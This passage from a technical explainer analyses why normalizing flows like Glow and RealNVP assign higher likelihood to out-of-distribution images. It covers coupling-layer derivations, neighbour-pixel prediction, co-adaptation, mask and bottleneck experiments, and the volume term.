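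Two other observations point to the architecture. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Schirrmeister and others, in which replacing Glow's convolutional layers with fully connected ones improved detection on the difficult pairs of datasets but worsened the likelihoods. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Kirichenko and colleagues said that random sum-product networks, another family of density models, detect OOD images much better even though they also learn from pixels by maximum likelihood. The reviewer objected that maximum likelihood is therefore not necessarily the cause, but this seems consistent with the paper's thesis that the objective matters less than the model.

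Training with more varied negative examples has a broader effect. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018), Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich took a PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10 and trained it for two more epochs with pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large and varied web collection from which they had removed the CIFAR images. The new loss was zero once a web picture's negative log-likelihood exceeded that of a CIFAR-10 image by one nat per pixel. They measured the AUROC on image sets not used in training.

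| Tested against | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.158 | 0.758 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.524 | 0.685 |
| Textures (photographs of surfaces) | 0.694 | 0.888 |
| Places365 (photographs of scenes) | 0.748 | 0.893 |

The average over eight test sets rose from 0.658 to 0.837. The reversal on SVHN disappeared, but a house number still received a higher likelihood than a CIFAR-10 photograph about one time in four. The collection also consists of natural images, like CIFAR-10 and most of the test sets. Training lowers the likelihoods of the images in the collection, and the model's likelihoods for other images still depend on how it generalizes from them.

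### Better fit and worse detection

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that fitting the training distribution and detecting data from other distributions are different goals, so a model that comes closer to the true density will not necessarily detect such data better. Judging whether x comes from another distribution requires the ratio p(x | OOD) / p(x), and a model of the training data provides only the denominator.

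The paper's simplest example is one-dimensional. The familiar data come from a Gaussian with mean 0 and the unfamiliar data from a Gaussian with mean 2, both with variance 1. The model is a Gaussian with variance 1 and an adjustable mean μ. The best fit is μ = 0, where the AUROC is only about 0.855 because the model also assigns low likelihood to familiar points far to the left. As μ moves towards minus infinity, the fit worsens without limit, but the AUROC rises to its maximum of about 0.921.

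The larger experiment uses features from a ResNet-50 image classifier trained on ImageNet, taken from the last layer before the class scores. Li and colleagues modelled these features with a Gaussian mixture that had one cluster per ImageNet class, centred on the class's average feature vector. They estimated the covariance, which sets the shape of the clusters, from the spread of the training features around their class averages. They then moved the covariance step by step towards the identity matrix, which makes every cluster round. The likelihood of held-out ImageNet features fell, while the AUROC against ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from classes outside ImageNet's 1,000, rose at every step.

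With the fitted covariance, a deviation counts most in directions where the training features hardly vary, and with the identity matrix it counts equally in all directions. The weighting that best describes ImageNet was evidently not the best for detecting the new classes. Other ways of damaging the model could easily have made detection worse, so the experiment doesn't mean that a bad fit generally helps detection. The experiment also modeled features rather than pixels and didn't use a flow.

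There is some evidence from flows on pixels as well. Zhang and colleagues treated a pretrained Glow as the true distribution, so they knew the exact density. They drew 40,000 images from it and briefly trained a smaller Glow on them. The smaller model fit these images clearly worse than the pretrained one (3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45), but it separated them from CelebA slightly better (AUROC of 0.98 against 0.96). Li and colleagues trained RealNVPs of various sizes on CelebA and tested how well they detected CIFAR-10. The models with the lowest likelihoods did poorly, but beyond a certain point higher likelihood came with a lower AUROC.

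## Predicting hidden pixels from their neighbours

Negative training can produce flows that assign higher likelihood to images of clothing than of digits, so ordinary maximum likelihood must lead the same architecture to a different solution. Nearly all the weights in RealNVP and Glow are in the st-networks inside the coupling layers. What these networks learn depends on how a coupling layer can raise the likelihood, which can be worked out exactly for a single layer.

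### What maximum likelihood rewards in a coupling layer

A coupling layer turns a hidden value x into y = (x + t) exp(s). Let r = x + t be the residual, the error of the prediction −t. Suppose that y goes straight into the latent code, as can happen at the end of each scale in RealNVP. The hidden value then adds s to the volume term and −½y² − ½ log 2π to the latent term. Since y = r exp(s), the total is

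s − ½ r² exp(2s) − ½ log 2π.

Raising s increases the first part but makes the second more negative, especially when r is large. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that a large scale therefore raises the likelihood only where the flow's prediction is accurate.

To find the best s and t, hold the visible values fixed and average over the hidden values that occur with them in the training data. The average of r² is the variance σ² of the hidden value plus the squared distance between −t and its mean. Only the distance depends on t, so the best prediction −t is the mean of the hidden value given the visible ones. Apart from the constant, this leaves s − ½σ² exp(2s). Its derivative, 1 − σ² exp(2s), is zero when exp(s) = 1/σ, so the best scale is one over the standard deviation of the residual. With this scale, the average contribution is

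−log σ − ½ − ½ log 2π = −log σ − 1.419.

Halving the typical prediction error therefore adds log 2 = 0.693 nats, or 1 bit, to the log-likelihood per hidden value. The one-weight flow z = ax had the same optimum, a = 1/σ, but it used a single σ for all the data, whereas a coupling layer can use a different σ for every pixel, depending on what surrounds it.

The expression is also the log-density at x of a Gaussian with mean −t and standard deviation exp(−s). Training such a layer is therefore a regression in which the network predicts a value and an error bar for each hidden pixel. In the earlier example, the network predicted 99 with an error bar of 4 grey levels, so the true value of 103 was one error bar away.

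Draxler, Schwarz and colleagues prove this result for an isolated layer in *Characterizing The Role of A Single Coupling Layer in Affine Normalizing Flows*. They scale before shifting, so their best t is the negative mean divided by σ. They also trained one layer on artificial two-dimensional data in which the mean and standard deviation of the hidden value both varied with the visible value. The learned mean and standard deviation closely followed the true ones.

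They also calculate how much one layer can improve the fit. If the hidden value has mean m and standard deviation σ given the visible ones, the layer lowers the Kullback-Leibler divergence by the average of

½ (m² + σ² − 1 − log σ²).

If a hidden value has overall mean 0 and variance 1, and the visible values don't help predict it, then m = 0 and σ = 1, and the layer gains nothing. If they predict it to within σ = 0.1, then m² averages 0.99 and the gain is log 10 = 2.30 nats, or 3.3 bits. Only the mean and standard deviation matter, because an affine layer can't change the shape of the distribution. When Draxler and colleagues made the hidden value uniformly distributed around its mean, it was still uniform after training.

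In a deep flow, most layers pass their output to another layer instead of the Gaussian, and a later layer can shrink what an earlier one stretched, so the formula is only a guide to what each layer does. Universality results suggest that the same kind of gain is available throughout the stack. According to *On the Universality of Volume-Preserving and Coupling-Based Normalizing Flows* (2024), as long as the output is not yet a standard Gaussian, some rotation followed by another affine layer can lower the loss by moving conditional means towards zero or conditional standard deviations towards one. Layers that train together don't necessarily each lower the loss in this way, and Draxler and colleagues say that their single-layer results do not yet explain why deep affine flows work so well.

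### The gain from a smoother image

The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from a trained flow. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the residuals of training images have a standard deviation of 0.1, so the best scale is 10. For a smoother, unfamiliar image, the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.05. The st-network may use the same scale for both images, or it may respond to the smooth surroundings by raising the scale to 20. The last row is for an image of uniform noise, where the layer predicts each hidden pixel by the average of four neighbours, which leaves residuals with a standard deviation of 0.32.

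| Image | Scale exp(s) | s | Average of ½y² | s − ½y² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training image | 10 | 2.303 | 0.500 | 1.803 |
| Smoother image, fixed scale | 10 | 2.303 | 0.125 | 2.178 |
| Smoother image, adapted scale | 20 | 2.996 | 0.500 | 2.496 |
| Uniform noise, fixed scale | 10 | 2.303 | 5.208 | −2.905 |

With a fixed scale, the smoother image gains 0.375 nats (0.54 bits) per hidden pixel, all from the latent term. With an adapted scale, it gains 0.693 nats (1 bit), all from the volume term. Neither gain requires any resemblance to the training images beyond smoothness. A constant-volume flow can get only the fixed-scale gain, and a constant-volume Glow also gave SVHN higher likelihood than CIFAR-10.

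These gains are the right size to explain the real reversal. In the Glow experiment by Nalisnick and colleagues, SVHN scored 1.075 bits per dimension better than CIFAR-10, slightly more than the gain from halving the residuals. If every residual were Gaussian with the same standard deviation, CIFAR-10's score of 3.464 bits per dimension would imply a standard deviation of 2.7 grey levels out of 256, and SVHN's 2.389 would imply 1.3. Training on SVHN itself improved its score by another 0.332 bits, equivalent to shrinking the residuals by about a fifth.

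The fixed-scale gain cannot exceed ½ nat, or 0.72 bits, because the average of ½y² cannot fall below zero. The adapted gain can be much larger, but it is limited by the dequantization noise, which has a standard deviation of 0.29 grey levels. Because of this noise, an affine layer that predicted a plain grey square perfectly would still score about 0.25 bits per dimension. Glow's score for such a square, 0.589, is not far above that. RealNVP also limits the gain by computing s as a learned number times a hyperbolic tangent, which stays between −1 and 1, so s can't exceed that number. Once s is near that limit, an image gains mainly by having more flat pixels.

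The penalty for poor predictions has no such limit. In the table, noise scores 4.7 nats (6.8 bits) per hidden pixel lower than the training image. Adapting the scale to about 3 would reduce this gap to 1.2 nats.

### How the masks favour nearby pixels

The st-network can use any visible value in its receptive field, so the mask affects which relationships are easiest to learn. Dinh and colleagues chose RealNVP's two masks to "exploit the local correlation structure of images". The checkerboard mask hides all three colour values of a pixel, so the network cannot infer a pixel's red value from its green one and has to rely on the surrounding pixels.

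As a simplified case, suppose two pixels follow a joint Gaussian with correlation ρ. Predicting one from the other multiplies its variance by 1 − ρ², which raises the log-likelihood by −½ log₂(1 − ρ²) bits. The gain is 1.68 bits for a close neighbour with ρ = 0.95, but only 0.21 bits for a distant pixel with ρ = 0.5. Training would therefore favour close neighbours even if the mask made every pixel equally accessible.

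The channel-wise masks also keep close neighbours visible, because they come after a squeeze. If the mask hides the two lower pixels of every 2 × 2 block, each hidden pixel has a visible one directly above it and another directly below it in the next block. Dinh and colleagues chose the channel-wise split to avoid repeating the checkerboard's division of the pixels.

Glow squeezes each 2 × 2 block of a colour image into 12 channels and mixes them before the first coupling layer. That layer then predicts six of the mixed channels from the other six and from mixed channels in surrounding blocks. The visible channels can include information about other colours of the same pixel, which makes prediction even easier.

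The st-networks are also convolutional, so they apply the same weights at every position. This makes it easier for them to learn a general rule for filling in a pixel than a rule that applies only in the middle of a picture of a truck. When Dinh and colleagues generated samples two and ten times as large as the training images, the texture stayed smooth across the picture. They explained that the network can detect a pixel's position only through effects at the edges of the image.

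### Why the rule works on other images

A rule such as "a hidden pixel is close to the average of its neighbours" holds for trucks, faces and house numbers. *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks* (Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues, 2020) measured this by subtracting the average of the 3 × 3 neighbourhood from each pixel. The differences were centred on zero for SVHN, CIFAR-10 and 80 Million Tiny Images, with the sharpest peak for SVHN. A simple neighbour rule therefore makes the smallest errors, on average, on SVHN's house numbers.

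They then computed a crude score for each image by estimating the density of the differences with a 100-bin histogram and summing the log-densities over all pixels. This isn't a real likelihood, because every pixel is both predicted and used to predict others. Even so, its Spearman correlation with Glow's likelihood on SVHN and CIFAR-10 images was above 0.83. (A Spearman correlation compares two rankings and equals 1 when they are identical.) A small Glow trained only on 8 × 8 patches had an even higher correlation with the full one, above 0.95.

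In another test, Schirrmeister and colleagues separated local statistics from content by combining the Fourier amplitudes of one image with the phases of another. The amplitudes determine how strongly pixels at each distance are related on average, and the phases mostly determine where edges and shapes lie. The combined image looked more like the one that supplied the phases. However, its Glow likelihood had a correlation above 0.8 with that of the image that supplied the amplitudes, and below 0.05 with that of the image that supplied the phases. This is strong evidence that Glow's likelihood depends on how predictable pixels are from one another and hardly at all on what the picture shows.

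In *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling*, Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh (2021) tested how much of the ranking neighbours can explain on their own. They used a local version of PixelCNN, which predicted each pixel from only the 24 earlier ones within three rows and three columns of it. The network's first layer had a 7 × 7 window, and later layers processed each position separately, so no information could come from farther away. The table gives bits per dimension for this model and for a full one. KMNIST consists of handwritten Japanese characters.

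| Trained on | Scored images | Full model | Local model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.12 | 3.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 3.33 | 3.35 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST | 2.78 | 2.89 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 1.50 | 1.49 |
| FashionMNIST | KMNIST | 2.48 | 2.44 |

The local model reproduces the whole reversal, with SVHN leading CIFAR-10 by 1.12 bits per dimension, compared with 0.99 in the full model. Information from more distant pixels helps the full model only on familiar images, so it slightly reduces the reversal. Even when the local model could use only the four adjacent earlier pixels, MNIST scored 1.54 bits per dimension and FashionMNIST 3.17. Samples from the local model had consistent textures but no recognizable content.

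CelebA is an exception, since both models give it lower likelihood than CIFAR-10. A local rule that works on any photograph does not work equally well on all of them. The Glow trained on patches is more direct evidence for flows than the PixelCNN, which is not a flow and predicts pixels in a fixed order from one side only.

The fully connected Glow that Schirrmeister and colleagues trained has no built-in preference for neighbours, because its layers treat near and distant pixels alike at the start of training. Its AUROC on FashionMNIST against MNIST was 0.81, compared with 0.15 for the convolutional Glow. It also fit the data worse, at 4.8 bits per dimension instead of 2.9, so the change affected much more than the use of neighbours. When one Glow was trained on each dataset, the correlation between their likelihoods was 0.85 for convolutional networks and −0.2 for fully connected ones,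 so evidently only the convolutional pair had learned similar rules.

Predicting a pixel from its neighbours fails on noise because the neighbours carry no information about it. In *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) trained a Glow model on CIFAR-10 that separated CIFAR-10 from uniform noise with an AUROC of 1.000, but from single-colour images with an AUROC of only 0.024. To make images between these two extremes, they averaged noise over blocks 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 pixels wide and enlarged the results back to 32 × 32 by repeating pixels. The likelihood rose with each increase in block size.

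Averaging lowers the contrast as well as flattening the image, because it pulls the pixel values towards mid-grey. Lower contrast can raise the likelihood even if the shapes stay the same. When Nalisnick and colleagues moved the pixels of CIFAR-10 and SVHN images closer to mid-grey, both sets received higher likelihoods. One reason, from the derivation, is that halving the contrast halves every residual of a neighbour average, with the same gains as in the illustration.

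The flows also seem to respond poorly when neighbouring pixels are noisy. A model that widened its predicted distributions enough would need about 8 bits per dimension for noise. The PixelCNN++ that Serrà and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 came close, averaging 8.22. The Glow that Nalisnick and colleagues trained needed almost twice as many bits for random inputs. Its scales were evidently too large for such inputs, perhaps because photographs contain few patches of pure noise from which the st-networks could learn when to lower them.

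### What plots of s and −t show

Kirichenko and colleagues looked for the neighbour rule inside trained flows. They ran an image through a flow and recorded each coupling layer's input, along with the scales s and predictions −t from its st-network. They then reversed the squeezes to return every value to its place in the picture, and plotted the results for each layer as images, with lighter shades for larger values. If a layer predicts its hidden pixels well, the plot of −t looks like the layer's input.

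The first example is a RealNVP trained on ImageNet photographs at 64 × 64. In its first coupling layers, −t was a very close estimate of the layer's input for both an ImageNet photograph and a CelebA portrait. Kirichenko and colleagues remark that the flow had seen nothing similar to the portrait in training, which is doubtful because many ImageNet photographs include people.

A small RealNVP trained on FashionMNIST had only two coupling layers, both with checkerboard masks. When it received an MNIST digit, its st-networks filled in the hidden pixels as easily as they did for clothing. The scales were largest in the background and in large patches of one colour, where the networks could predict that a pixel surrounded by black is black. Large scales add directly to the volume term. An MNIST digit has a mostly black background, so much of its likelihood can come from pixels that contain no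 part of the digit.

The plots show that a network trained on clothing does not guess badly when shown a digit, but this alone does not explain the ranking. Kirichenko and colleagues write that flows predict hidden pixels "equally accurately" on familiar and unfamiliar data and therefore give the unfamiliar data high likelihood. Equal accuracy would produce roughly equal likelihoods, with an AUROC near 0.5. An AUROC of 0.06 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN requires the predictions to be better on house numbers, as the neighbour differences suggest they are. Likewise, a flow trained on SVHN gives CIFAR-10 lower likelihood because the pixels of photographs are harder to predict from their neighbours, whichever set the flow was trained on.

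The likelihood gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN corresponds to residuals of about 2.7 grey levels out of 256 for CIFAR-10 and 1.3 for SVHN, a difference too small to see in plots of −t. The plots also show only a few selected images, so we can't use them to estimate how often prediction fails. A bright patch in the plot of s for a middle layer doesn't necessarily mean a high likelihood, because a later layer may undo the stretch.

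As a stronger test, Kirichenko and colleagues narrowed the middle of each st-network so that it could no longer copy its input to its output. A RealNVP with these narrower networks, trained on FashionMNIST, gave MNIST much lower likelihood than before, while the likelihood of FashionMNIST stayed about the same. This supports the idea that the reversal depends on accurate prediction of hidden pixels, although narrowing the networks may do more than limit their use of neighbouring pixels.

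In the two-layer flow, the first layer predicts half of the pixels from the other half. The second layer then has to predict that other half from the first layer's outputs, which are scaled residuals, so it has no neighbouring pixel values to use. Draxler and colleagues prove that if the hidden values equal a function of the visible ones plus independent noise, whose size may also depend on the visible ones, the best single layer makes its outputs independent of the visible values. A second layer would then have nothing to predict from. But the second layer in this flow predicts accurately, which suggests that the first layer leaves information about the visible pixels in its outputs. Kirichenko and colleagues call this co-adaptation, and they made it easier to see by hiding the top or bottom half of the image instead of every second pixel.

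## Passing information between coupling layers

A horizontal mask hides the top or bottom half of an image from a coupling layer's network. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a RealNVP with three such layers on FashionMNIST. Layer 1 changes the bottom half using the top half, layer 2 changes the top half using the bottom, and layer 3 changes the bottom again. Hidden pixels have no visible neighbours except along the boundary between the halves, so the networks can't fill in most of them from adjacent pixels.

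Plots of the predictions −t showed that layer 1 predicted the bottom half poorly and barely changed its input. Layers 2 and 3 reconstructed their hidden halves almost perfectly for both MNIST digits and clothing.

The result for digits is surprising because the lower half of a handwritten digit often doesn't determine the upper half. A single vertical stroke could belong to a 1, a 4, a 7 or a 9, and a network trained only on clothing has even less basis for predicting the rest. Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that layer 1, whose input is the top half, writes information about it into the bottom half, and that layer 2 decodes this information. Similarly, layer 3 recovers the bottom half from what layer 2 has written into the top.

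This is stronger evidence of co-adaptation than the result from the two-layer flow with checkerboard masks. In that flow, the hidden pixels already contain information about the visible ones because neighbouring pixels are similar, and an imperfect first layer could fail to remove it. The bottom half of a digit originally contains little information about the top half, so layer 1 must have added that information.

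### A worked example with two values

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from a trained flow. Each "image" has two values, top and bottom, on a scale from −1 to 1, where one grey level is 2/256, or about 0.0078. The top value a has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. The bottom is black in every image, so subtracting the constant for black leaves only the dequantization noise b, which has a standard deviation of 0.29 grey levels, or 0.00226.

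1. Layer 1 adds a tenth of the top value to the bottom, which becomes b + 0.1a. It doesn't rescale anything, so it adds 0 to the volume term. The added trace has a standard deviation of 0.05, or about 6 grey levels, which is faint in a plot but 22 times larger than the noise.
2. Layer 2 multiplies the bottom by 10 and uses the result, a + 10b, as its prediction of the top. The error is −10b, with a standard deviation of 0.0226. The best scale is 1/0.0226, or about 44, which adds 3.8 nats to the volume term. The top now holds −442b.
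3. Layer 3 works out b from the top and subtracts it from the bottom, which leaves 0.1a. This has a standard deviation of 0.05, so the layer scales it by 20 and adds 3.0 nats. The bottom now holds 2a.

The volume term is 6.8 nats. A flow without co-adaptation could get the same total by scaling the top by 2 (0.7 nats) and the bottom by 442 (6.1 nats). Its latent codes would also be the same, except that the values are swapped and one has the opposite sign. Both flows therefore give every image exactly the same likelihood.

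Layer 2 still looks impressive in isolation. Its prediction of the top half is off by about 3 grey levels out of 256, which would be invisible in a plot, and it contributes 3.8 nats where direct scaling of the top would give 0.7. Layer 3 gives back the difference, because the trace has made the bottom half 22 times more spread out than it was. The strength of the trace, call it c, cancels out of the total:

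log(c / 0.00226) + log(1 / (0.5c)) = −log 0.00226 − log 0.5 ≈ 6.8.

| Strength of the trace c | Error of layer 2's prediction (grey levels) | Volume from layer 2 | Volume from layer 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 29 | 1.5 | 5.3 | 6.8 |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 6.8 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 6.1 | 0.7 | 6.8 |

The reconstruction improves a hundredfold from the first row to the last, and the likelihood doesn't change at all.

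The error −10b also doesn't depend on a, so layer 2 reconstructs the top half equally well whether it comes from a shirt, a digit or random noise. The latent term does depend on a, through the code 2a. An unfamiliar set of images whose top values had a standard deviation of 0.3 would gain 0.32 nats on average, exactly as much as under direct scaling. A good reconstruction in a middle layer is therefore evidence that the flow has learned a generic transformation, but not that the transformation has raised the image's likelihood. Kirichenko and colleagues infer high likelihood from accurate predictions, which is safe for a layer that feeds the latent code directly but not for a middle layer.

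Training the layers one at a time would never produce this arrangement, because the best single layer would scale the bottom by 442 and lower the Kullback-Leibler divergence by 5.6 nats. Layer 1 in the example instead raises the divergence by about 0.001 nats, which makes sense only if later layers use the trace. Draxler and colleagues built flows layer by layer on toy data and found a gap between this and joint training. Co-adaptation may be part of what joint training adds, although they did not look for it.

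### How passing information could raise the likelihood

In the example, co-adaptation neither helps nor hurts, so it's not obvious why training would lead to it. In real images, unlike the example, each half has structure of its own. A coupling layer with a horizontal mask treats the hidden pixels as independent of one another given the visible half, so it can't use the resemblance between neighbouring hidden pixels. Passing information between coupling layers is a way around this.

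The last row of the table contains the key step. With c = 1 and no rescaling, the three layers do the following:

- the bottom becomes b + a,
- the top becomes a − (b + a) = −b,
- the bottom becomes (b + a) − b = a.

The two values have changed places, apart from a minus sign. A flow could apply the same three steps to every second pixel of the top half and swap them with pixels from the bottom. A fourth layer could then predict the top pixels that stayed in place from their visible neighbours, as if it had a checkerboard mask.

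*Representational Aspects of Depth and Conditioning in Normalizing Flows* proves a general version of this. A constant number of affine coupling layers can exactly represent any permutation of the values or any of Glow's 1 × 1 convolutions. The choice of mask therefore doesn't limit what a sufficiently deep flow can represent. It may still affect what the flow learns, and the plots by Kirichenko and colleagues don't show whether their horizontal-mask flow rearranges pixels like this.

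The example also suggests that information passes more easily through images with predictable backgrounds. The trace 0.1a is easy to read because the bottom half is black and varies only by the noise. If the bottom value varied as much as the top one, with a standard deviation of 0.5, layer 2 could predict a only to within 0.498, hardly better than the 0.5 it would get without the trace. A real st-network uses many pixels at once and can do better, for instance by reading a fine pattern on top of a smooth background, but it still needs a background it can predict. Kirichenko and colleagues make the same point about simple images such as SVHN's, where large patches of one colour make information easy to encode and decode.

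### Changing the masks

If neighbour prediction and co-adaptation produce the reversal, then making them harder should weaken it. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with three RealNVPs of the same size, each with eight coupling layers and no squeeze. One used checkerboard masks, which allow both mechanisms. Another used horizontal masks, which remove the visible neighbours but still allow co-adaptation.

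For the third flow, they designed the cycle-mask, which splits the image into four quadrants. Each layer changes one quadrant and reads only the previous one. For example, if layer 1 changes quadrant 2 using quadrant 1, then layer 2 changes quadrant 3 using quadrant 2, layer 3 changes quadrant 4 using quadrant 3, and layer 4 changes quadrant 1 using quadrant 4. Information about quadrant 1 must therefore be preserved through three transfers before a layer can use it to predict quadrant 1, compared with one transfer for horizontal masks.

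Each flow was trained on FashionMNIST and on CelebA, and the likelihoods were plotted as histograms, but no AUROCs were computed. The last row of the table gives the result of a separate experiment on the st-networks, described below.

| Flow | Trained on FashionMNIST, tested on MNIST | Trained on CelebA, tested on SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard masks | MNIST higher | SVHN higher |
| Horizontal masks | MNIST higher on average, but by less | SVHN higher on average, but by less |
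| Cycle-mask | FashionMNIST higher on average | SVHN slightly higher |
| Narrow st-networks | FashionMNIST higher | SVHN slightly higher |

The first three rows are in the order the two mechanisms predict. Removing the neighbours helps a little and obstructing co-adaptation helps more, but neither fully corrects the ranking of faces against house numbers.

However, this comparison does not isolate the effect of co-adaptation. The cycle-mask flow has the same number of layers and the same architecture as the other flows, but it is weaker in ways unrelated to co-adaptation. Each cycle-mask layer changes only a quarter of the values, so eight layers change each value twice, while the other flows change each value four times. The st-networks also receive a quarter of the image as input instead of half.

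The histograms suggest that the cycle-mask model is weaker. In the workshop version of the paper, Kirichenko and colleagues plot the CelebA results on an axis from −15,000 to −6,000 nats for the checkerboard and horizontal masks, and from −18,000 to −9,000 for the cycle-mask. An axis range only roughly indicates where the log-likelihoods lie, but if they all fell by 3,000 nats, the drop would be about 1.4 bits per dimension, three times the difference between RealNVP and Jet on CIFAR-10.

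### Narrowing the st-networks

The other intervention restricts the st-network without changing the masks. Kirichenko and colleagues inserted a bottleneck after the network's middle layer, made of one fully connected layer that compresses the signal to l numbers and another that expands it to its previous size. They used st-networks without the original RealNVP's extra skip connections from intermediate layers to the output, which would have let information bypass the bottleneck.

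The first checkerboard layer on a 28 × 28 picture reads 392 visible pixels. With l = 10, the network's entire output for the 392 hidden pixels depends on ten numbers. Ten numbers are enough to describe roughly what kind of garment is in the picture and how bright it is, but not to copy each pixel from its neighbours. The limit also reduces co-adaptation, since a layer can't encode a detailed copy of one half of the picture in the other through ten numbers, and a later layer couldn't decode one.

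Flows trained on FashionMNIST with bottlenecks of 100, 50 and 10 units all ranked FashionMNIST higher, although the histograms overlapped more at 100 units than at 50 or 10. For flows trained on CelebA with bottlenecks of 150, 80 and 30 units, the ranking improved as the bottleneck narrowed, but SVHN still ranked slightly higher.

The ordinary flow fills in the hidden pixels of whatever picture it receives. Plots of s and −t for the ten-unit flow show that its st-networks could no longer do this accurately for MNIST digits in the intermediate layers, and that their outputs in the middle layers looked like FashionMNIST clothing. These errors lower a digit's likelihood because the scales suit images that the network can predict.

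The bottleneck restricts both mechanisms, and may restrict other useful computations as well, so it does not separate their effects. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Kirichenko and colleagues remarked that variational autoencoders usually have a bottleneck too and still show the reversal. This is a fair objection to any general claim that narrow networks repair the ranking, but it is weaker against the specific claim about flows. A variational autoencoder's bottleneck lies between the image and its reconstruction, whereas the flow's bottleneck lies inside each layer's prediction of some pixels from others.

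### Fit and sample quality

The bottleneck improves the ranking but also lowers the likelihood of the training images, at least at the smaller sizes. The paper's text, however, describes the likelihood of FashionMNIST, the training set, as unchanged while that of MNIST falls. The fully connected Glow also improved the ranking while lowering the likelihood of the training images.

When Zhang and colleagues used negative training on a PixelCNN++, with FashionMNIST as the target and MNIST as the other set, it reversed the ranking and worsened the fit by only about 0.02 bits per dimension. Better ranking doesn't require a much worse fit, so the modified flows probably fit worse because their changes block computations that also help with familiar images. The obvious one is predicting pixels from their neighbours, which improves the fit on any photograph.

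Larger and newer flows show the same effect. Kolesnikov and colleagues varied the masks of a Jet with 32 coupling layers, trained on ImageNet at 64 × 64. Jet cuts each image into 256 patches, which are 4 × 4 pixels at this resolution. A spatial layer hides whole patches, so pixels inside a hidden patch have no visible neighbours, while a channel-wise layer hides a random half of the values within every patch. The best mixtures, with two to five channel-wise layers for every spatial one, reached about 3.72 bits per dimension. Channel-wise layers alone came close to this, but spatial layers alone did worse, at 3.79 to 3.84, depending on how the layers split the patches. The difference between 3.72 and 3.84 is about 1,500 bits per image.

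So even a deep flow with Transformers does not make up for an unhelpful mask, although a few extra layers could in principle rearrange the values. These results measure how well Jet fits ImageNet and don't directly show what likelihood it would assign to unfamiliar images.

The effect on generated images is harder to judge, because Kirichenko and colleagues print samples from each modified flow next to its histograms but don't measure sample quality. They conclude more generally that "properties that enable flows to generate high-fidelity images" can harm OOD detection. A drop in likelihood is consistent with this, but a model can have high likelihood and still produce poor samples. Theis and colleagues showed that mixing a good model with 99% noise barely lowers its likelihood.

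One reviewer also pointed out that a flow trained on faces generates faces, which it could not do if it had learned only correlations between nearby pixels. In the published version, Kirichenko and colleagues agree that flows often produce samples similar in content to the training data, but leave open how they do it. A flow could learn this content and still assign high likelihood to other kinds of images if content accounts for only a small part of the likelihood. The reviewer estimated that the content takes perhaps 20 bits and the pixel values about 20,000, so even a tiny difference in how predictable the pixels are would outweigh the content.

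### Co-adaptation under ordinary masks

Kirichenko and colleagues observed co-adaptation in a small flow with horizontal masks, which standard RealNVP and Glow models do not use. For checkerboard and channel-wise masks, they "hypothesize that the same mechanism applies", in combination with local colour correlations. This is hard to check because a layer that predicts its hidden pixels well could be using either the visible neighbouring pixels or information passed on by earlier layers.

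The reviewer who raised the point about samples also complained more broadly that the paper presents hypotheses suggested by its observations as established facts, but called the co-adaptation result extremely interesting in its own right. The NeurIPS meta-review judged the experiments well designed but mostly empirical, and asked for some of the conclusions to be reworded. The workshop version of the paper says that the interventions "show a trend" in line with the two mechanisms, while the conference version says that they support the mechanisms.

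A direct test would change only the trace. One could run a digit through layer 1, replace layer 1's contribution to the hidden pixels with the one it makes for a different image, and check whether layer 2 then reconstructs the other image's pixels. In a flow with ordinary masks, this would show how much of a layer's information comes from genuine neighbouring pixels and how much was encoded by an earlier layer. The cycle-mask and the bottleneck can't separate the two because they change the whole flow and require retraining.

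## The volume term and the latent term

A flow computes the latent term and the volume term separately before adding them, so one can see how much each contributes to any image's log-likelihood without retraining the flow.

### Where SVHN's lead comes from

In 2018 Nalisnick and colleagues plotted histograms of the two terms for a Glow model they had trained on CIFAR-10. SVHN scored slightly lower than CIFAR-10 on the latent term, as expected for unfamiliar images, but the whole SVHN distribution was clearly higher on the volume term. SVHN's total log-likelihood was higher by about 2,290 nats per image on average. Since its latent term was lower, its volume term must have been higher by more than that.

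Choi and colleagues inferred that a flow with a Gaussian latent distribution must place SVHN codes closer to the origin than CIFAR-10 codes, because SVHN gets higher likelihoods. This inference is valid only if the volume term is the same for every image. In the affine Glow, the SVHN codes lie slightly farther from the origin on average.

The volume term also dominates the ranking within a single dataset. In *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, Lu, Hao and Chen (2026) ranked CIFAR-10 images by their likelihood under a Glow trained on CIFAR-10. This ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.9975 with the volume term and 0.588 with the latent term. They suggest that the latent term varies too little to matter much, because most codes have about the same length. For exact Gaussian codes with 3,072 entries, log p(z) has a standard deviation of 39 nats, or 0.018 bits per dimension. SVHN's lead over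 CIFAR-10 in log-likelihood is about 58 times this standard deviation.

### Sensitivity and the constant-volume control

The volume term is high where small changes to the pixels cause large changes in the code, so Nalisnick and colleagues suspected that maximum likelihood was training flows to be too sensitive to such changes. Researchers have usually trained networks to be less sensitive. Contractive autoencoders, for example, are trained with a penalty on the size of their Jacobian's entries, and Bishop showed in 1995 that adding noise to the inputs during training has a similar effect.

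Nalisnick and colleagues also examined how large the volume term could get. If f stretches no distance by more than a factor L, the volume term is at most D log L, which increases with the number of dimensions D. They trained RealNVP on copies of a two-dimensional toy dataset, with up to 100 dimensions in total. As the dimension increased, the volume term rose and the latent term fell.

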